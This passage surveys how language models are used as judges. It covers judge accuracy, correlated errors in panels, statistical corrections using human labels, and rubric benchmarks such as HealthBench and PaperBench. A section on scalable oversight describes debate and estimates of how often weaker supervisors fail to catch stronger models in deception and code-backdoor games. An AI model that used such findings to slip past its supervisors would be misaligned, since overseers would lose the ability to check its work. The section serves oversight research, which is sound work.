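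This produced 350 pairs covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Another 270 pairs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a total of 620.

Each judge evaluated every pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. A judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, because it would have to pick correctly twice, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0. The table gives results on the 350 GPT-4o pairs.

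| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PandaLM | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 35.7% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

PandaLM and JudgeLM matched human preferences about as well as GPT-4 did on PandaLM's own test, but they were of little use on this one. Models that reason at length before answering scored highest. o3-mini scored 70.6% with low reasoning effort, ten points lower than with high effort.

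Current models do much better. The best judge in Norman and colleagues' 2026 study scored about 96% on the same 350 pairs. That study scored GPT-4o ten points higher than Tan and colleagues had, so the results are not directly comparable, but this difference is too small to explain the rise in the best score.

Overall, each judge was about as accurate at judging pairs as at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. The gap was larger in some subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics, GPT-4o was better at judging (75.0%) than at solving (58.9%).

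Judges also struggled to spot errors in answers they had written themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on pairs of its own. Part of the drop came from the second set being harder, since other judges also did worse on it, but GPT-4o still scored 53.9% on that set. A model may be convinced by its own wrong answers when it judges them.

### Agreement across 20 datasets

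Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH (not to be confused with JudgeBench), uses human judgments as gold labels, and these may be wrong. The results show how much the models' agreement with people depends on the task. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa on some of the tasks with fixed categories.

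| Task | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction, ordinary cases | 0.84 |
| Whether a summary is consistent with its source | 0.72 |
| Which answer follows the instruction, deliberately misleading cases | 0.58 |
| Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 0.49 |
| Medical safety | 0.01 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 |

GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28. A negative kappa means a model agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Some models refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. Random verdicts would pull kappa towards zero, so they can't explain a negative value by themselves. People also disagreed about safety. Individual raters reached a kappa of only 0.27 with the combined human verdict on DICES-990, compared with 0.74 on the summaries.

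Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on tasks with graded scores, all the models they tested correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts' ratings. They suggested that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as the models seem to, but they did not test this. The models also agreed with people more closely on human writing than on machine-written text, which is what LLM judges mostly grade. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

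These models date from 2024, and the best judges have improved since. But a single model's results ranged from 0.84 to −0.24, which is still a good reason for developers to test a judge on the task they want to use it for.

### Panels and shared errors

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can take a majority vote of several. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), or 89.6% of the time in total. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

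In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table gives their kappa with human annotators on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
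| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. But Haiku alone did almost as well as the panel, and slightly better on HotpotQA. GPT-4 also brought in outside knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

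The panel was more useful against self-preference. On one set of questions, each model that also served as a judge scored itself more generously than the other judges did. Averaging the panel's scores reduced this effect because its members favoured different models. Averaging would not have reduced a bias that all three shared, such as a preference for long answers.

Several later studies measured how much judges' errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That sounds low, but a standard formula shows its effect. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, then n judges provide as much information as this many independent ones:

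n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Ignoring shared errors can also produce false findings. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another until the researchers accounted for these errors.

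*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even more overlap when nine leading models from seven families judged how one sentence relates logically to another. The nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and the best single judge always did at least as well as the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

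Choosing the most accurate models as judges may make their errors overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. This was more common among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

Judges of different types may still make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated, even with more advanced versions. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the human labels. If raters follow a convention that is not in the instructions, every judge that follows the instructions will appear to make the same mistake.

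A panel of LLM judges is most useful when its members have different biases, and a developer needs some trusted labels to find out whether they do. Agreement among the judges is weak evidence that they are right, because shared errors also produce agreement.

### The dispute over relevance judgments

Shared errors are also central to a dispute in information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers test these systems on a fixed set of queries and documents, with labels that record which documents are relevant to each query. People traditionally supply the labels, but UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the relevance assessor used for Microsoft's Bing, generates them with a language model.

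Upadhyay and colleagues, who developed UMBRELA, favour replacing human labels with model labels. Soboroff (2024) opposed this in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, as did Clarke and Dietz (2024) in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. Model labels are attractive because they are cheap, so researchers can label far more documents. Researchers can also use them to rank whole search systems well, despite some random errors on single documents.

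*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised the main objection, circularity, before UMBRELA appeared. Suppose ten documents are truly relevant to a query, and the model labels eight of them as relevant, along with two that aren't. A search system that uses the same model to choose documents will return exactly the ten labelled as relevant and score 100%. A better system that returns the ten truly relevant documents will score 80%. Because the model's labels define a perfect score, the test can't show when a system judges relevance better than the model does.

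*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* also gives two possible replies. The labelling model may be too expensive to run as a search system, or it may have information that search systems lack. The first reply does not hold if a system uses a cheap method to find a few dozen candidates and has the expensive model rank only those. The second depends on the test setup, since the model has no extra information if it receives only the query and the document.

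Close agreement between model and human labels on today's search systems would not settle the dispute. The objection is strongest for systems built on the labelling model and for future systems that recognise relevant documents better than it does. A comparison that includes neither kind provides little evidence about how accurately the model's labels would measure their performance.

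## Correcting judges with human labels, and grading systems as capable as the judge

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct its overall score without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Estimating the error rate requires a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. A few hundred human labels are often enough to be useful, but their number limits how precise the corrected score can be.

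### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The answers a judge passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that it missed:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, solving this equation for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

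true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 60% of a system's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the corrected estimate of the share of good answers is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. This matches the observed pass rate, because if 462 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes about 439 of them and about 161 of the 538 bad ones, for a total of 600.

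An uncorrected judge can underrate a system as well as overrate it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Such a judge overrates systems whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the differences between systems, so a true difference of ten points appears as six.

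Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six chatbots from 2023, treating the votes as the truth and using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They measured the judge's error rates on a random 10% of the comparisons, corrected its win rates on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average error for all six chatbots. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but their average width ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to distinguish chatbots with similar win rates.

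The formula gives unreliable estimates when the judge is little better than chance. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem and a related one, in which developers measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every system.

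Suppose the judge is more lenient with one system, so that its specificity is 0.60 on that system's answers instead of 0.70. If 46% of the answers are good, the judge passes about 65%. Using the old specificity, the formula then estimates that 54% are good, which is eight points too high. A judge that favours its own model family could cause this error, so each system needs at least some labels of its own.

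### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average directly. It takes the judge's average score on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human score − judge score) on labelled answers

Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 200 of the 10,000. People pass 90 of the 200 (45%), while the judge passes 118 (59%). The judge's pass rate on this sample is 14 points higher, so we subtract 14 points from 60% and estimate that people would pass 46% of all 10,000 answers.

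The developer could also ignore the judge and report the 45% from the human labels. The table compares the options, assuming the judge wrongly rejected five good answers in the sample and wrongly passed 33 bad ones.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1 point, but biased |
| 200 human labels alone | 45% | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 47% | ±8.0 points |
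| Prediction-powered inference | 46% | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 46% | ±5.3 points |

The tuned version gives the judge more weight the more closely its verdicts follow the human labels. Here it is as precise as about 340 human labels would be. The error-rate correction is less precise than the 200 human labels alone, even though it also uses 10,000 verdicts from the judge.

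Lee and colleagues worked out when the error-rate correction is worth using. Even with unlimited verdicts, a judge's sensitivity and specificity, if equal, must both exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than human labels alone. If both are 0.90, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the system's true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

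The error-rate correction is better suited than prediction-powered inference to reusing labels from an older system. Suppose the older system gave good answers only 20% of the time. With the error rates from the first example, the judge would have passed 43% of its answers, which is 23 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 23 points from the new system's 60% pass rate and give 37%, when the true rate is 46%. The error-rate correction still gives 46%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs a fresh random sample of labeled answers from each system.

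Prediction-powered inference can also fail when labels are very scarce. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that it was sometimes less accurate than using the human labels alone. With so few labels, the estimate of the judge's average error is rough, and correcting for it can add more noise than it removes.

### Testing whether a model can replace a human grader

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth. When people often disagree, a developer may instead want to know whether a model would do as well as one more human grader. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of this:

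1. At least three people label a shared set of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The tester sets one person's labels aside, then measures how well that person and the model each match the remaining people on every item.
3. The tester calculates how often the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Equal matches count for both.
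4. A significance test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of model labels. Calderon and colleagues allowed 10 points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts.
5. The tester repeats this for each person and adjusts for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

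Suppose that on 100 items, a model and an expert do equally well on 70, the model does better on ten, and the expert does better on 20. The model then does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%. The model trails by ten points, which is within the allowance of 20, and the result is statistically significant before the adjustment for repeated testing. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

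Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, the news summaries used to test G-Eval. With four worked examples, two models passed on SummEval. MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model passed with any prompting method, although GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time.

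That result doesn't prove that the models were poor judges of chatbot answers. Only about two people had labelled each MT-Bench item, so the test often compared the model with a single remaining person. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell whether the model or a person matches the group better.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if the test rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

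They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used its best prompting method. All models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed most often but still failed on four of the 20 datasets.

One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the test's decisions agreed with measured accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

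### When people reasonably disagree

Human labels can differ because someone made a mistake or because an item has more than one reasonable label. A sarcastic joke may be offensive to one careful reader and harmless to another. If the developer records the majority's choice as the gold label, a judge that gives the other reasonable answer is marked wrong.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares two ways of asking for labels. In the usual method, forced choice, a rater has to choose one option. With a response set, the rater marks every option they consider reasonable. Suppose two raters both consider "offensive" and "not offensive" reasonable labels for the joke. Under forced choice, they may pick different labels and appear to disagree, but their response sets are identical.

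Replacement tests have a similar weakness when raters belong to groups with different views. Omar and colleagues simulated a large group and a small one, each with its own idea of the correct labels. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, even though it did not represent the smaller one. The researchers recommend testing the model separately against each group if both views matter.

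Very noisy labels can also make a useless judge look acceptable. Omar and colleagues' allowance grows with human disagreement, and in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement among people fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Several of their human preference datasets were below that level, including one comparing computer-generated speech, where agreement was 0.01.

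### Why a judge can save at most half the labels

Prediction-powered inference lets developers use fewer human labels, but the reduction is smallest for the systems they most want to test. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. This limit applies to any correction method that is right on average, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

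The theorem applies when each answer is either right or wrong and the developer chooses the answers to label at random. The correction may use the judge's verdicts but not a model of why the judge errs on particular questions. "No more accurate" means the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly.

The proof has two steps. First, Dorner and colleagues showed that no such correction can beat the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the tuned version makes each gold label worth

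1 / (1 − r²)

ordinary labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. They then proved that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the system. One label is then worth at most 1 / 0.5 = 2.

In the table's example, a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each judge agrees with the gold labels on 900 of the 1,000 answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, of 100 | Right answers rejected, of 900 | Observed pass rate | Value of 100 gold labels |
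|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 100 | 80% | 180 labels |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 90% | 125 labels |
| Passes everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 labels |

The strict judge catches every wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are right. People still have to label many answers to find out how many of the rejections are mistakes. The balanced judge reports the exact pass rate, but the developer can't know that without checking. The third judge provides no information, despite its 90% agreement.

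A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues showed that at 85% agreement, a judge might put two systems in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Even at 99% agreement, the gap has to be more than two points to guarantee the right order. These are worst cases, but leading systems often differ by only a few points.

The ranking can even reverse when every system is better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. One system gets the same 80 right plus five more, and a second gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The judge marks each additional correct answer as wrong, so the first system scores 95 and the second 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95. Critics of model-written relevance labels worry about the same circularity.

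Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on real data. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge always reduced the number of gold labels needed by less than half. The same was true on MMLU, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker system. The savings were often well below the limit. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased them, but they were still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

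The cost of expert labels therefore remains a problem for each new flagship model. If a company needs 1,000 expert labels to measure a model's accuracy precisely enough, and the only available judges are no better than the model, using those judges can reduce the number of labels needed to 500 at best.

A more accurate judge can save more human labels. With prediction-powered inference, the limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system being graded, and to a factor of 20 if it makes a tenth as many. There may be no judge this accurate for a newly released model, unless checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Developers can't assume that it is, because on JudgeBench, models were only about as good at judging answers to difficult problems as at solving them.

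### Written critiques as help for human graders

These methods all need people who can label outputs reliably. When an output is too hard for people to judge unaided, a model might help, for instance by pointing out a possible flaw and leaving the person to decide whether it is real.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a passage. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When summaries were deliberately misleading, people who saw the criticisms also found the intended flaw about 50% more often.

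Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the study suggested that even they could detect problems that their critiques left out. A grader who relies on the critiques will miss those problems. People could also do the task unaided if they read carefully, so the results are better evidence that critiques save attention than that they help people evaluate output beyond their understanding.

OpenAI later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues (2024) described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The researchers could then check other critiques of the same code against these descriptions, and they trained the model on contractors' ratings of critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

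CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject correct code. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The test mostly covered short pieces of code with errors located in one place, but a design flaw in a large program may not be confined to one place.

### Debate between models

A single critic may be wrong or argue well for a false claim, as GPT-4 did when it explained contradictory verdicts on the same MT-Bench answers. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. This method assumes that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend, which would let the judge find the truth without being able to work it out alone.

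Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or a weaker model, could not read the story, but a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine.

| Judge | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
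| Weaker model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

Guessing between the two answers would give 50% accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy, which suggests that on these questions persuasiveness helped the correct answer more than the false one.

Anyone with time to read the story could have answered most of the questions in this experiment. The judges lacked information, and verified quotations gave them some of it. This is different from the problem of a judge who has all of a difficult proof but lacks the ability to follow it.

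Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind studied both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, coding and logic, and all the judges were language models. They compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

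Debate was more accurate than consultancy on every task. It also improved on letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the source text, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge had all the information, such as mathematics. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, though less than in earlier studies. The case for debate is therefore weakest for output that the judge can see in full but can't understand, which is the kind debate is meant to handle.

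In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) quantified how a gap in ability affects oversight. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to supervise or catch the other, then estimated the success rate of a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a somewhat stronger model. For a final model 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% at finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. These projections from simple games are rough guides at best, but they don't support relying on weak supervisors without another check.

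### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers such a check. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof as code in a language called Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Steps that merely look plausible fail the test, and a confident tone has no effect. If the program accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written in Lean is proved, even if nobody has understood the argument.

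Without this, checking a long proof usually depends on experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After feedback from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Experts judged another attempt wrong, though OpenAI had been confident in it.

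In August, OpenAI released ten more results with Lean proofs. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no uses of it.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that they covered 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest needed ordinary checking, and there were far too many for mathematicians to review quickly.

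The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

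In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician who asked GPT-5.6 Sol for its opinion reported that it had called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. The verdict may be right, or the model may have failed to follow a correct proof. A reader has to examine the proof to find out, so the verdict is mainly useful as a reason to do so. By contrast, if Lean rejects a step, it identifies exactly where the formal argument fails.

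Formal checking also avoids the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because checking a completed Lean proof is much easier than finding one. Translating the argument into Lean is often the difficult part. Mint reported that OpenAI, which claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, said its model took about 88 hours to develop the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

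People still have to check that the Lean theorem means what the paper claims. For example, one conjecture says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If a faulty definition counted every odd number as prime, this would be easy to prove, since any even number is one plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof because every step would follow from the faulty definition. To catch such errors, an expert has to read the definitions and the final statement carefully, but this is far less to check than the whole proof. Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or important.

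## Rubrics for expert and long-form work, 2024 to 2026

A program can check a Lean proof but not most medical answers, legal memos or sales forecasts. An LLM judge can compare two of these, though it may prefer one just because it is longer or better formatted. Rubric grading replaces "which is better?" with many small questions, such as whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance.

Prometheus used written rubrics in 2023, but it gave each answer one overall score. In August 2024, Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, introduced BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks whose rubrics add points for required content and subtract them for errors. In 2025, OpenAI published PaperBench, HealthBench and GDPval, three large tests of expert work.

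### From criteria to a score

HealthBench, which covers conversations about health, shows the usual procedure:

1. A physician reads a conversation and lists what a good reply should contain and what it should avoid.
2. The physician gives each criterion points according to its importance, with negative points for undesirable content.
3. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. It repeats this for every criterion.
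4. A program adds up the points for the criteria that the reply met and divides by the total of all the positive points.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had chest pain for half an hour and that it is spreading to his left arm. The chatbot explains in plain words that this may be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance, but suggests that he first rest for 20 minutes to see if the pain passes.

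| Criterion | Points | Judge's mark | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | 10 | met | 10 |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 5 | met | 5 |
| Tells him not to drive himself | 3 | not met | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | met | 2 |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | met | −8 |

The total is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Meeting the last criterion counts against the reply, which could confuse a judge. Under the grading prompt, reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), the judge must therefore decide whether the reply fits the criterion, not whether the reply is good.

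Small changes in a criterion's wording can greatly change the score. If the first criterion said "call an ambulance immediately", the reply would fail it, because the judge has to check every part of a criterion. The total would drop to −1, or −5%.

Adding up points also lets good content offset dangerous content. The reply in the example scores 45% even though its advice to wait could be fatal. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, calls HealthBench's method compensatory and instead checks whether a reply covers enough of the criteria to meet a threshold.

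### PaperBench: a tree of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Two engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the replicated paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, each small enough for an expert to check in less than 15 minutes.

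Each rubric is a tree that divides the replication of a whole paper into the paper's main contributions, and then into smaller and smaller requirements. The judge marks only the criteria at the ends of the branches, and every score above them is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a rubric has two main branches, one for implementing the method (weight 1) and one for matching the results (weight 3). An agent that scores 50% on the first and 0% on the second gets an overall score of (1 × 50% + 3 × 0%) / 4 = 12.5%.

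The number of criteria makes the test look larger than it is, because each paper counts equally in the final score no matter how many criteria it has. One paper has 1,963, nearly a quarter of the total, and another has only 69.

The judge is OpenAI's o3-mini. For each criterion, it reads the paper and the relevant parts of the agent's submission, choosing up to ten files if the whole submission is too long. Grading one submission costs about $66. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would need 12 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour.

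To test the judge, the researchers graded replication attempts for five papers by hand and compared the marks using macro-F1. This measure first calculates an F1 score for each of the two possible marks:

F1 for "met" = 2 × (criteria both marked "met") / (criteria the judge marked "met" + criteria the experts marked "met")

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Like kappa, it is low for a judge that gives every criterion the same mark. If experts mark 30 of 100 criteria as met and the judge marks none as met, the F1 scores are 0 for "met" and 0.82 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.41.

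| Judge | All criteria | Code is written correctly | Code ran | Results match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

The judges were least accurate when they had to read code and decide whether it was correct, and agents earned most of their points on those criteria. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main test, 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on criteria about writing code, 1.8% on running it and 0.7% on matching the paper's results.

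Starace and colleagues treated the human marks as perfect and did not measure how often two experts would agree, so we can't tell how close 0.83 is to expert level. They called the judge a reasonable stand-in for a person but acknowledged that it was less accurate than an expert.

### HealthBench: physicians' criteria

Arora and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *HealthBench* from 5,000 conversations, and it uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote *HealthBench*'s 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

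Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. Arora and colleagues used these to test the judge. Physicians checked 29,511 responses against them and gave 60,896 marks, or about two per response. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 and got 0.707.

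This is lower than the 0.83 in PaperBench, but the physicians also disagreed with each other. When Arora and colleagues scored individual physicians in the same way, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a physician, scoring higher than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

The result covers only the consensus criteria. In the AI Overviews study, about 85% of the criteria were written by physicians for individual conversations, and the judge may be better or worse at grading those.

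Rubrics can contain bad criteria, which even a perfect judge can't fix. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared medical guidelines with the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. It found that the guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. These counts are approximate because a language model did most of the checking, with some manual verification. On those 28 criteria, a judge that follows the rubric exactly may reward advice that goes against the guidelines.

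### GDPval: comparing work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks usually take hours and produce files such as slide decks and spreadsheets.

For its main results, GDPval had experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, instead of using rubrics. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons on 220 public tasks.

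Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement by giving 1 point when two graders had the same verdict, 0 when they chose opposite winners, and 0.5 when only one declared a tie. The automated grader averaged 65.7% agreement with experts, while experts averaged 70.8% with each other. The half points make both figures higher than they would be on a stricter measure, and a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

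The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models, which may be another case of self-preference. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI offered it as a cheaper option but still recommended human experts.

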